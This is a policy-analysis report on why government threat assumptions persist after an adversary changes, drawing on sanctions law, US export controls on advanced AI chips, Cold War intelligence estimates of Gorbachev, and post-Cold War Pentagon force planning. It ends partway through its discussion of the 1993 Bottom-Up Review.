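# How Threat Assumptions Outlive the Adversary: Defence Planning, Export Controls and AI Strategy

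## What threat assumptions are and where institutions keep them

Governments build armed forces, agencies, laws and technology controls around assumptions about an adversary, and those assumptions can remain in place after the adversary weakens, changes or disappears. A small, well-documented American case is the Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974, which made normal tariffs for most communist countries depend on free emigration. *Jackson-Vanik amendment repealed; Magnitsky provisions draw Russian ire* (Crook, 2013) recounts that Congress adopted it to press the Soviet Union to let Soviet Jews leave. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013), the amendment applied to Russia for another 21 years, until President Obama signed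 its removal on 14 December 2012, although presidential waivers had given Russia normal tariffs in practice since June 1992.

### The parts of a threat assumption

A threat assumption is a working premise, underlying plans, budgets or laws, about who the adversary is, what it can do and what it intends. Many official documents call some country a rival. This report uses "adversary framing" for that kind of description in strategy, law or public argument, whether or not any plan, budget or law depends on it.

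A test for this comes from RAND, the American research institute, which worked on long-range planning for the US Army as the Cold War ended. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. They count it as important if its negation would force significant changes to them. A premise is what Dewar, in his 2002 book of the same title, calls "load-bearing" if, for example, an army would have to disband divisions were it false, and it is rhetoric if nobody would have to do anything differently.

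Defence analysts usually split a threat into capability and intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the formula to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because threat is the product of capability and intent, reducing either to zero reduces the threat to zero. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted to reduce capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations. At the end of the Cold War, as Greenhough points out, the Soviet collapse instead removed the intent and left the capability in place.

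"Zero" is probably too strong for what happened, since both terms are estimates and nobody can observe intent directly. They also change at different speeds. A new government can alter a country's intentions within weeks, while an arsenal takes years to build or scrap. This difference is central to many disputes about whether to drop an old assumption. Both sides can be right about the facts when one points to the friendly new government and the other points to the missiles, adding that there would be no time to rebuild what had been cut if the government turned hostile again.

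Singer's formula leaves out the defender's own vulnerabilities. Buzan (1991) treats security as an interplay of threats and vulnerabilities, and warns against overemphasising either. The same missile is more dangerous to a country without warning radar than to one with it, so a country's vulnerability can change even if the adversary does nothing. Dewar gives an example from 1987, when RAND researchers reviewed a proposed American military doctrine and found that it assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. If the United States had lost that lead, the Soviet threat would have grown even without a change in Soviet intentions. The doctrine's writers revised it to address the assumption openly.

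### Five places of storage

Few organisations write their assumptions down in one place. Dewar describes how premises that planners once stated openly get "buried and forgotten in the standard operating procedures" and the culture of the organisation, until they become hard to challenge because everyone accepts them. There are five main places to look for threat assumptions.

The most obvious place institutions keep threat assumptions is in their analysts' beliefs. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for use inside the CIA, Heuer (1999) argues that an analyst's mind-set works as a lens and that, "once formed, it resists change" (*Keeping an Open Mind*). Analysts update slowly because they interpret new evidence through the belief it should test. This is not simply incompetence, since the CIA's *Combating Mindset* observes that the agency in effect pays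 analysts to have a view of what is likely in a country before they read the day's reports, and that production units favour people with ready explanations. It adds that views built on long study are usually right. The habit does its damage on the rare days when something fundamental has changed.

Institutions also keep threat assumptions in planning scenarios. A defence ministry cannot size an army against danger in general, so it describes a specific war against a specific enemy and works out what forces would win it. Under the American two-war standard, adopted in 1993, the Pentagon sized its forces to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. Dewar and colleagues thought planning around the single most likely future was reasonable in a stable period such as the Cold War but dangerous in an unstable one. Scenarios change slowly because changing one means redoing the many calculations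 that depend on it.

Organisations and budgets hold threat assumptions in the form of units, bases, career paths and contracts. These assumptions are slow to change because the people who know most about a threat often have jobs that depend on it. The GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019), a review of the Pentagon's force planning by the US Congress's audit office, gives some support for this. It found that the military services' own analyses "largely supported the status quo" at a time when the Defense Department was insisting that it must urgently change. That finding doesn't prove self-interest, because GAO also found that the department struggled to agree on a common starting point for analysis, and without one the existing force is the natural default.

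In domestic politics, threat assumptions appear in speeches, votes and party positions. They change slowly because politicians take the blame if they declare a threat over and it returns, but seldom face any for leaving the old description in place. They can reduce this risk by pointing to other adversaries when they drop one. After President Trump announced in May 2025 that he would end sanctions on Syria, the House Republican Policy Committee's *Unwinding Syria's Sanctions Regime* defended the decision as a means of defeating the Islamic State group and "boxing out Chinese and Russian influence".

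Finally, a threat assumption can stay in law whether or not anyone still believes it. Laws are slow to update because they stay in force until someone deliberately ends them, even if ending them would be easy. The US Commerce Department, for example, screens technology transactions using a list of "foreign adversaries". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of foreign adversaries* lets the Secretary of Commerce revise the list with immediate effect and without public comment. American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and Washington soon eased many of its sanctions on the country, as Faegre Drinker's *Unpacking the Recent Changes to the Venezuela Sanctions Program* (2026) sets out. But on 7 August, the list still included "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro (Maduro Regime)" beside China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The regulation commits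 the Secretary to periodic review but sets no date for it.

### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between a datable change in the adversary or the relationship and the matching change in a plan, organisation or law. Without a fixed starting point, disputes about lag would become disputes about when somebody should have known. This report therefore measures lag from a public event, such as a state dissolving, a regime falling or two governments signing a treaty, to the date when the plan, organisation or law itself changes.

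Counting the lag from the day a regime falls is a crude rule. Soviet policy had been shifting for some years before December 1991, so counting from the dissolution makes institutions that were slow to notice look faster than they were. The rule can also make sensible caution look like delay, because the fall of a regime reveals little about what its successor wants. Anyone can check the length of the lag, but the length alone doesn't show whether an institution was too slow.

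Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria fell on 8 December 2024. The Caesar Act, a 2019 American law that threatened foreign companies with sanctions for dealing with the Syrian state, had a sunset clause that would end it that same month unless Congress renewed it. Congress extended the law by five years in the annual defence act, which the president signed on 23 December, two weeks after the regime fell.

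Relief then came in steps. The law firm Curtis (2025) lists a limited Treasury licence in January 2025, a much broader one in May together with a 180-day suspension of the Caesar Act, a presidential order in June, a second suspension, and then repeal. The White House's *Executive Order 14312* (2025), which revoked the main sanctions programme, is dated 30 June 2025, not quite seven months after Assad's fall. The repeal became law on 18 December 2025, a year and ten days after he fell (*Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026).

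So a single event produced two lags, largely because a president can revoke an executive order alone, while ending a statute takes Congress. The broad licence and the suspension had removed most of the practical effect by late May 2025, so measured by the burden on a Syrian importer, the lag was about five and a half months for both instruments. Jackson–Vanik shows the same split on a larger scale, with a lag of 21 years on paper and about six months in tariffs. Any claim about a lag therefore has to specify whether it refers to the law on paper or to its practical effect.

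### Inertia, hedging and a threat that never went away

An instrument such as a law or a tank division can outlive the event that seemed to make it obsolete for at least three reasons. One is inertia, where nobody decided to keep it. Another is deliberate hedging, where somebody accepted that the threat had receded but kept the instrument in case the threat returned. The third is that the event changed less than it appeared to and the threat never went away. The instrument's survival alone does not show an outside observer which explanation is correct.

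The best evidence that a policy was a hedge is documents written before anyone challenged it. Dewar and colleagues describe a hedging action as one that prepares an organisation for the failure of an important assumption, and a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption's vulnerability is changing. A ministry that is really hedging leaves records of both. If it planned on a friendly Russia after 1991 but kept one tank factory open in case that plan failed, its files should contain the contingency it feared, what the factory cost, and some idea of what Russian conduct would let the ministry close it.

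Inertia leaves less evidence. The signs are reviews that fall due but are never held, official justifications that repeat facts from the old period, and officials who cannot name anything that would make them stop. Sometimes an instrument stays in force after failing its own test. The White House's *Proclamation 8920* (2012) acknowledged that Russia had been in full compliance with the emigration requirements of a 1974 American law since 1994. On the law's own terms, the government had certified for 18 years that the problem was gone. This rules out a continuing threat of the kind Congress had in mind in 1974, though some legislators may still have valued the law as leverage on other issues.

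Establishing that a threat never went away requires looking at the adversary, not the institution. The relevant evidence is what the adversary built, deployed or did after the event, and whether observers with no budget at stake, such as neutral governments or rival agencies, reach the same estimate. An agency's own assurance that the danger persists is weak evidence either way, because the agency would probably give it under any of the three explanations.

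The explanations can also overlap. One office may keep a division out of habit while another keeps it as a considered hedge. Officials defending a habit tend to call it a hedge once someone asks, so it matters when the justification was written. The hardest cases are those where the threat returns. A renewed danger shows that keeping the instrument was lucky or useful, but not that anyone kept it because they expected the danger to return. Evidence of foresight has to come from what people knew and wrote at the time.

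The Maduro entry could remain listed for several reasons. "Maduro Regime" could be read to cover people who governed alongside him and stayed on, in which case his capture did not make the entry obsolete. Washington might also be keeping the listing as a bargaining chip, or no one may have got round to reviewing it. A dated record of a review would do much to settle the question.

### Export controls and AI chips

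The current example of all this is the set of American export controls on selling advanced computer chips to China. An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most US export controls.

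BIS also publishes a licence review policy, the stated rule for deciding applications. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review the outcome is open. Two lists often determine how an export is treated. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and Country Group D:5 names the countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

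Developers train a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each pass, using thousands of specialised chips in parallel. Running the finished model for many users also takes a great deal of computing. A developer with more and better chips can therefore train larger models, try more experiments and serve more people. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make and ship, so a government can control them more readily than data and software, which copy easily across borders.

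In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that a foreign actor with enough computing power could train and run AI models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or that support cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The text uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order requires it.) The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick what an online shop or social network shows its users, because it sees no comparable danger in them.

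The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies from D:5 countries already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, but they could rent access to them in a data centre elsewhere. Now an exporter needs a licence, with case-by-case review, if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In the terms used above, the bureau was acting on American vulnerability, and through it on Chinese capability, without needing a new finding about Chinese intent.

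The Bureau of Industry and Security's picture of the adversary may not have been its own. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, and at their direction.

The country list contains most of the judgement about intent. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the new licence requirement for data centres depends on whether the customer belongs to Country Group D:5 or Macau. The rule thus identifies adversaries using a list that exists because of arms embargoes, and a country can leave that list without anyone reconsidering the chip rules.

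The White House decided in October 2025 to lift the arms embargo on Cambodia, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). The State Department changed its regulations on 7 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed the country from D:5 88 days later, on 3 February 2026. When the rule on rented computing arrived that November, Cambodian companies were no longer among its targets.

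## How analysts and leaders update their picture of an adversary

A ministry can plan around a threat only if somebody believes in it, and that belief should be the first thing to change when the adversary does. Heuer's remark that a mind-set resists change once it has formed leaves open how much resistance is reasonable. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they feel sure of the theory. He illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. The subjects took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and at first they sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards. After recognising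 one reversed card, they recognised others much faster.

Jervis thought it was sometimes reasonable to keep a belief despite contrary evidence. No theory accounts for every observation, and a researcher who dropped a well-supported one at each odd reading would make little progress. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently moved, decided that it couldn't have, and so missed the discovery of Neptune. Jervis was reluctant to blame him, since odd readings are often mistakes. The case for keeping an existing belief is stronger in foreign policy, because the rival may be trying to deceive. Someone with good grounds for thinking a government aggressive can logically distrust its friendly gestures, since an aggressor also has reasons to make them.

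A leader can be right about an adversary without being open-minded. Winston Churchill saw early what Hitler intended, but Jervis points out that Churchill fitted each Nazi move to his existing view, just as Neville Chamberlain, who misjudged Hitler, did. Jervis still expected most errors to come from people keeping an established view for too long.

### Bayes' rule and the weight of a signal

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability on new evidence, gives a standard for how far a person should move. In terms of odds it is:

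odds of hostility after a signal = odds before × (chance that a hostile rival sends it ÷ chance that a reformed rival sends it)

Suppose two analysts both put the odds that a rival is hostile at 9 to 1, a 90% chance. The rival then sends three friendly signals. The first analyst thinks each signal is three times as likely to come from a reformed government as from a hostile one, so each signal divides that analyst's odds by three. The second analyst puts that ratio at only 1.2.

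| Chance that the rival is hostile | Each signal 3 times likelier if reformed | Each signal 1.2 times likelier if reformed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 90% | 90% |
| After one | 75% | 88% |
| After two | 50% | 86% |
| After three | 25% | 84% |

The sceptic has broken no rule and moved in the right direction each time, yet ends almost as worried as before. The two disagree only about the ratio, which rests on a judgement of what a hostile rival would do. That judgement depends on the mind-set Heuer described.

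Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each signal is independent evidence. But a hostile government might plan all three signals as one charm offensive. In that case any government that sends the first signal, hostile or not, will also send the other two. The second and third signals then add nothing, and even the more trusting analyst should stop at 75%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether the three signals arrive over three years or in one afternoon. Jervis expected people to be more likely to rethink their whole image of an adversary when contradictory information arrives all at once, because the contradiction is harder to miss. If it arrives bit by bit, they can dismiss each piece as minor or add a small exception to their view.

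### Measuring how far experts moved

Nobody knows exactly how much more likely a diplomatic signal is under one reading of an adversary than under another, so it is hard to show that a particular person updated too little. The psychologist Philip Tetlock addressed this by asking experts in advance how confident they were in their own reading of a situation, how likely a given outcome would be if that reading were right, and how likely it would be if a competing one were right. Once the outcome was known, he could calculate from each expert's answers how much their confidence should have changed.

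Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on 284 people who professionally advised or commented on politics and economics. He sorted them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. According to Collins's summary of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes surprised by a result changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the opposite direction. If the rule required a fall from 90% confidence to 60%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 72% and a typical hedgehog at about 84%.

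These experts can't claim to have reasonably discounted the evidence, because they set the ratios themselves. Most were outside commentators, though, and intelligence officers with secret sources and a chain of review might do better or worse.

Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes how experts defended their failed forecasts. Some argued that the forecast's conditions had not been met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Others said that the predicted event had almost happened, or would still happen eventually. For example, a forecaster who had expected communist rule to last could point out that the Soviet coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. Still others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a dangerous state is safer than underestimating it.

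In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) traced his interest in the subject to the 1980s, when he watched American advisers on the left and the right explain away their mistakes about Gorbachev and the Soviet collapse. Such defences are sometimes fair. In *At Cold War's End*, a collection of declassified documents, the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer observes that US intelligence estimates from 1989 to 1991 often predicted an event correctly and were wrong only about how soon it would happen.

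### The estimates of Gorbachev, 1985 to 1990

After Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, American intelligence agencies gave their joint judgement of him in National Intelligence Estimates, which the Director of Central Intelligence issued to the president and senior officials with dissents recorded. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied these estimates for her 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, which draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She found that from 1985 to 1987 the agencies thought Gorbachev was making overtures to slow American defence programmes while preserving Soviet influence and relative military power. They treated his arms control offers as propaganda. A special estimate in 1986 attributed his pursuit of détente mainly to fear of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence.

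The agencies' first overall assessment of Gorbachev's reforms was the Director of Central Intelligence's *Whither Gorbachev* (November 1987). It described the reforms as potentially the most significant changes in Soviet policies and institutions since Stalin, but judged that Gorbachev still held to traditional objectives, including the advance of communism at the expense of capitalism. It considered a more efficient version of the existing system the most likely outcome, and put the chance of systemic reform at "perhaps less than one in three".

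The drafters also listed signs that reform was real: less central control of factory output, freer prices, more private business and wider public debate. These were sensible measures of domestic change, but they could hardly alter the estimate's conclusion about the threat, because the drafters had already written that the Soviet Union would remain the West's principal adversary whether Gorbachev succeeded or failed. In Bayesian terms, they had given reform a likelihood ratio close to one, treating it as about equally likely whether or not the country was an adversary. They expected successful reform to make sizable cuts in Soviet forces more likely, but thought it would pose "new threats as well as opportunities", since a more attractive Soviet Union might weaken the ties between NATO members.

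Those who dissented were no more hopeful. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency did not believe Gorbachev could cut overall defence spending in the period the estimate covered. The head of the National Security Agency thought Gorbachev's real purpose was to revive the party's control over the country.

During 1988 the agencies saw individual changes in Soviet policy fairly clearly. According to Fischer, a special estimate in March correctly explained why Moscow was leaving Afghanistan. Its drafters noted that others would see the withdrawal as a defeat for the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow's claimed right to keep communist governments in power by force. Yet the broader estimates still described Gorbachev's foreign policy as tactical. Yarhi-Milo notes that analysts used recent Soviet behaviour to judge particular issues but did not draw conclusions from it about his larger goals. This is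 close to what Jervis predicted for news that arrives in pieces, since analysts could treat each change as a separate issue.

In November 1988 a special estimate on arms control in Europe concluded that Moscow would prefer mutual reductions, which would preserve its numerical advantage, and that an acceptable agreement could take years. On 7 December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would unilaterally cut his forces by 500,000 men. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe and to remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft, all within two years.

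Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told Congress that the agency had not seriously studied whether pressure for political change was building in the Soviet Union. Fischer quotes him adding that he could not have published such a study if one had existed. Had his analysts forecast Gorbachev's 1988 troop cut a week earlier, MacEachin said, "we would have been told we were crazy". So part of the obstacle was how others would have reacted to such a forecast. Twenty years earlier, Jervis had proposed a remedy: assign someone to argue for the unpopular hypothesis, preferably someone who believed it.

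The speech led analysts to quickly revise their estimates of things they could count. In February 1989 the agencies wrote that 25 years of growth in Soviet ground forces had ended and was highly unlikely to resume before the end of the century, which they called a "drastic alteration" in their forecast. They had not yet changed their view of the forces in place, which they still called the largest concentration of military power in the world. Yarhi-Milo dates that change to late 1989, when the cuts had begun.

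Analysts disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (April 1989) again called the Soviet Union the principal adversary for the foreseeable future, and its main text included a section headed "Disagreements". Some analysts considered the new policies largely tactical, a breathing space before Moscow returned to its old ways, and pointed to past détentes that had failed. Others saw a fundamental rethinking, and cited the retreat from Afghanistan and the tolerance of power-sharing in Eastern Europe as historic shifts. Both groups had the same facts but disagreed about how strongly those facts supported each explanation. Together they named three things to watch over the next two to three years: real liberalisation in Eastern Europe, full implementation of the cuts, and conversion of arms factories to civilian work.

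The communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall within months. In September 1989 the agencies estimated that they would have four or five weeks' warning of the attack Warsaw Pact planners would prefer, longer than they had previously expected. In April 1990 they wrote that communist rule in Eastern Europe was finished and that the Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, was essentially dead as a military organisation. Analysts reached these conclusions without resolving the dispute over Soviet motives. While the withdrawals were under way, the National Intelligence Council, which oversaw the drafting of the estimates, still believed that Moscow intended them largely to make the West feel less threatened. It also judged that the Soviets would not endanger this aim for a short-term military advantage that the West would soon discover.

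### Why Reagan and Shultz moved first

Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, had fundamentally changed their view of Soviet intentions by mid-1988, but the intelligence estimates did not change until mid-1989. In 1986 Reagan still professed "no illusions" about those intentions. Yarhi-Milo finds that the two men began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted American terms for a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. They were persuaded in 1988, when Soviet troops started to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary to a Communist Party conference.

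Reagan also relied on evidence that required almost no sacrifice from Gorbachev. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to regard him as a friend, and was impressed when the Soviet Union began giving exit permits to people whose names he had privately handed over. In September 1987, Shultz trusted the Soviet foreign minister's private word that the Soviet army would leave Afghanistan. Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, and said later that he had put little trust in the intelligence agencies' reports on the Soviet Union.

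Caspar Weinberger, the Defence Secretary until late 1987, began Reagan's second term more hawkish than the president or Shultz, and his view never softened. In 1990 he wrote that neither the missile treaty nor the Afghan withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. He had met the Soviet leaders less often than Reagan or Shultz had, which Yarhi-Milo offers as one possible explanation for why his view didn't change.

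She takes such differences as evidence that observers pay selective attention. Leaders favour information that is vivid and personal, or that seems revealing in light of their own theories. Intelligence agencies favour what they know best, usually the rival's military inventory, which they can track and count. Leaders and agencies therefore discounted the evidence the other relied on. Reagan and Shultz seldom cited the Soviet arsenal as a guide to Soviet intentions, and Reagan liked to repeat that nations are armed because they mistrust each other. The agencies gave little weight to the withdrawal from Afghanistan or to domestic reform. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which made Moscow look more hostile. Inside the CIA, MacEachin was already warning about these overestimates in 1986.

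The evidence about agencies is weaker than the evidence about leaders. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that the agencies' estimates fit equally well with a simpler theory, in which analysts look at weapons because weapons are informative. Her three cases also all concern democracies judging dictatorships. *From Prediction to Learning*, an article on security experts, attributes their poor updating partly to a habit of treating other governments' intentions as private information that nobody can examine.

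Her British case shows that the leader who first comes to trust an adversary is not necessarily the better judge. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler would keep his promises. Some colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence, and in March 1939 Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Reagan later trusted his impressions from face-to-face meetings in much the same way, but by mid-1988 he could also point to Soviet troops leaving Afghanistan.

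A leader's change of view also doesn't pass automatically to anyone else. When George Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suspected Gorbachev's motives, and his Secretary of State, James Baker, thought Gorbachev aimed to split NATO. Bush ordered a review, and as it neared completion the agencies delivered their divided April estimate. In May he announced that a new relationship "must be earned". If Yarhi-Milo is right about what agencies notice, a president who wants the estimates to reflect his new view before he leaves office should seek changes that analysts can count, such as withdrawn divisions and destroyed missiles, because more summits would do little to change the estimates.

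### Slow updating as a guard against deception

Defenders of the agencies can reply that a hostile government would have wanted Americans to believe what Reagan came to believe. Scowcroft, who had watched the détente of the 1970s fail, thought Gorbachev was potentially more dangerous than his predecessors, because each of them had eventually done something aggressive enough to end the West's wishful thinking.

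The reply is strong for 1985 and 1986, when Gorbachev was mostly making proposals, because a deceiver can make proposals without giving anything up. An analyst could fairly have used a ratio near 1.2 then.

The case for suspecting deception is much weaker for 1988. Deception works by giving up little and gaining a lot, and by then Gorbachev had accepted unequal missile cuts with inspectors on Soviet soil, terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. He was also withdrawing from Afghanistan. A hostile Soviet Union might have done these things under economic pressure, so they did not prove that its aims had changed, but they were surely much more likely from a reforming one. According to Yarhi-Milo, US intelligence agencies did not adjust their view of his aims in response to such major concessions. Caution about deception can't explain that, since it is a reason to discount words more heavily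 than actions.

By April 1989 the agencies were cautious in a better way. They had written down what Moscow would be unlikely to do if it were insincere, and they revised their judgements of the threat as Moscow did those things. Their delay in updating did little damage under Reagan, because he and Shultz largely ignored the estimates. The later comparison of early and late updating covers whether updating too quickly would have done more.

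The analysts who called the changes tactical were partly right about Gorbachev. According to Fischer, he wanted relief from the arms race so that he could rebuild the Soviet system, and he hoped to keep or even enhance its superpower status. Anatoly Dobrynin, his former ambassador in Washington, believed that Gorbachev never foresaw Eastern Europe leaving the Soviet orbit within months. Even if an agency had known Gorbachev's intentions perfectly in 1988, it would probably still have forecast that the Soviet Union would remain a rival, because that was what he intended.

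## How the Pentagon sized its forces after the Soviet Union

Whatever analysts believed about Gorbachev, the Pentagon had to decide how many divisions, ships and aircraft to keep. It did much of this through planning scenarios. For each one, planners set the enemy, the place, the amount of warning and what would count as winning, then ran the campaign in computer models and war games to work out how many units it would take.

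Les Aspin, President Clinton's first Defence Secretary, set out one such calculation in *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993). His planners concentrated on two scenarios, an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea. In both, an army strong in tanks attacks an outnumbered neighbour at short notice, while most American forces are still far away. The planners expected such an aggressor to have 400,000 to 750,000 people under arms, 2,000 to 4,000 tanks and 500 to 1,000 combat aircraft. American forces would halt the invasion, build up strength while wearing the enemy down, counter-attack, and leave some units behind to keep the peace.

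For one such war, the planners wanted four or five Army divisions of 10,000 or more soldiers each and ten Air Force fighter wings of about 72 aircraft each, plus bombers, aircraft carriers, Marines and special forces. They doubled most of the list for two wars at nearly the same time.

| | One war | Two wars | Force planned for 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Army divisions | 4–5 | 8–10 | 10 |
| Fighter wings | 10 | 20 | 20 (7 in reserve) |
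| Heavy bombers | 100 | 200 | up to 184 |
| Aircraft carriers | 4–5 | 8–10 | 12 (1 for reserves and training) |

The two-war scenario determined the totals for divisions and fighter wings. The plan included more carriers than two wars would need because the Navy also wanted to keep some on patrol near Europe, the Persian Gulf and north-east Asia in peacetime.

Small changes to the inputs can change these totals substantially. Conetta (1996), in *The Development of America's post-Cold War Military Posture*, gives the example of the ships that carry heavy equipment to the Gulf. If the invaders advance slowly enough for each ship to make two trips instead of one, the United States needs far fewer ships, and a few days can make the difference. Assumptions also interact. Official estimates of how long Army reserve combat units needed to train before going to war ranged from 75 to 120 days, while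 the Pentagon wanted to win within 100 days. Many reserve units would therefore arrive too late to help, so the Army needed more full-time soldiers.

Conetta, who worked at the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group that favoured a smaller military, thought that such cautious choices compounded. If planners pad five assumptions by 10% each and the effects multiply, the final requirement rises by about 61%. Political leaders see the total but seldom the padding. The people who choose the scenario therefore largely determine the size of the force, if there is money to pay for it.

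### The Base Force, 1989–1992

Officials fought over planning scenarios because much depended on them. *The Development of the Base Force* (Jaffe, 1993) describes a dispute over one that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had adopted in the late 1970s, in which a Soviet invasion of Iran set off a world war. Planners on the Joint Staff, which serves the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, re-examined it in the late 1980s. By then, intelligence agencies expected about two weeks' warning of a planned Soviet attack in Central Europe and a month's warning of one on Iran. The planners concluded that a president on the brink of war in Europe was unlikely to send troops to the Gulf and then divert them to Europe soon afterwards. They wanted to plan for an Iraqi attack on the Arabian Peninsula instead.

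Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's policy chief, objected. He had helped get the Iran scenario adopted a decade earlier, and he thought planning for the region should still emphasise the Soviet threat. The argument went on for months and held up the guidance that the armed services needed to prepare their budgets. In January 1990 the two sides settled on a scenario of an Iraqi attack in which the Soviet Union played a much smaller part, sending aircraft but no ground troops.

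By then General Colin Powell, who had been Reagan's national security adviser, had become Chairman. Jaffe attributes Powell's conviction that the Soviet changes were fundamental mainly to his meetings with Soviet leaders, which fits Yarhi-Milo's finding about Reagan and Shultz. On 6 November 1989, three days before East Germany opened its borders, Powell gave his staff notes on the world he expected in 1994. He predicted that the Soviet Union would become a federation or commonwealth, cut its military budget by 40%, halve its forces and leave Eastern Europe. He thought the United States was most likely to become involved in Korea and the Persian Gulf.

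Powell's notes proposed cutting the Army from 18 active divisions to between 10 and 12, and the Navy from 551 ships to 400. Richard Cheney, the Defence Secretary, doubted that the Soviet threat had fallen so far, but by June 1990 he had accepted the cuts, according to the RAND study *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen, 2018). President Bush announced them on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait.

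The resulting plan, the Base Force, kept 12 active Army divisions, 451 ships, 26 fighter wings (11 of them in reserve) and 1.6 million active troops. Compared with 1990, it cut units by 25%, manpower by 20% and the budget by 10%. It also trimmed purchases of the B-2 bomber and the C-17 transport. *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources* (Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner, 2001) notes that a budget deal between the White House and Congress that October then required a 25% budget cut. Much of the extra saving came from spending less on new equipment.

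Powell grouped the units of the Base Force into Atlantic, Pacific, contingency and nuclear forces, rather than deriving it from a particular pair of wars. He chose the name to suggest the minimum force a superpower needed. The budget also shaped the plan. Budget analysts on the Joint Staff had begun looking for cuts in October 1988 because they expected defence spending to fall by about a quarter over five years.

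When senators questioned Powell in March 1992, Carl Levin doubted that the Pentagon had planned in 1990 for a Soviet collapse that came a year later. Powell offered to show him two-year-old charts forecasting a 50% cut in Soviet forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Base Force Meets Option C*. Jaffe worked for the Joint Chiefs' history office, and Powell wrote the foreword to her study, but the dated notes she cites support his account.

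Levin's criticism still had merit. Powell had forecast a much weaker Soviet Union, but by 1992 it no longer existed. GAO's *Army Force Structure* observed that security conditions had changed since planners set the Base Force requirements, which raised the question of whether to change them again. Even so, the Pentagon had moved quickly. Bush announced the plan less than nine months after the Berlin Wall fell and 16 months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

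### From "win-hold-win" to two wars

As a congressman, Aspin had argued that the country should build its new military from the bottom up rather than subtract a percentage from the old one. *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that as Defence Secretary he settled the budget before he knew what force it would buy. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained of "numbers grabbed out of the air". The Joint Staff spent the summer of 1993 looking for forces that would fit the budget. Clinton wanted to cut $104 billion from the Bush administration's $1,325 billion plans for 1995 to 1999. Aspin's review found $91 billion of that, including $24 billion from fewer units, $21 billion from missile defence and $32 billion from other weapons and investment.

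The review compared four options:

| Goal | Active Army divisions | Aircraft carriers | Fighter wings (active + reserve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win one war | 8 | 8 | 10 + 6 |
| Win one war and hold in a second | 10 | 10 | 13 + 7 |
| Win two wars at nearly the same time | 10 | 11, plus 1 in reserve | 13 + 7 |
| Win two wars and run a smaller operation | 12 | 12 | 14 + 10 |

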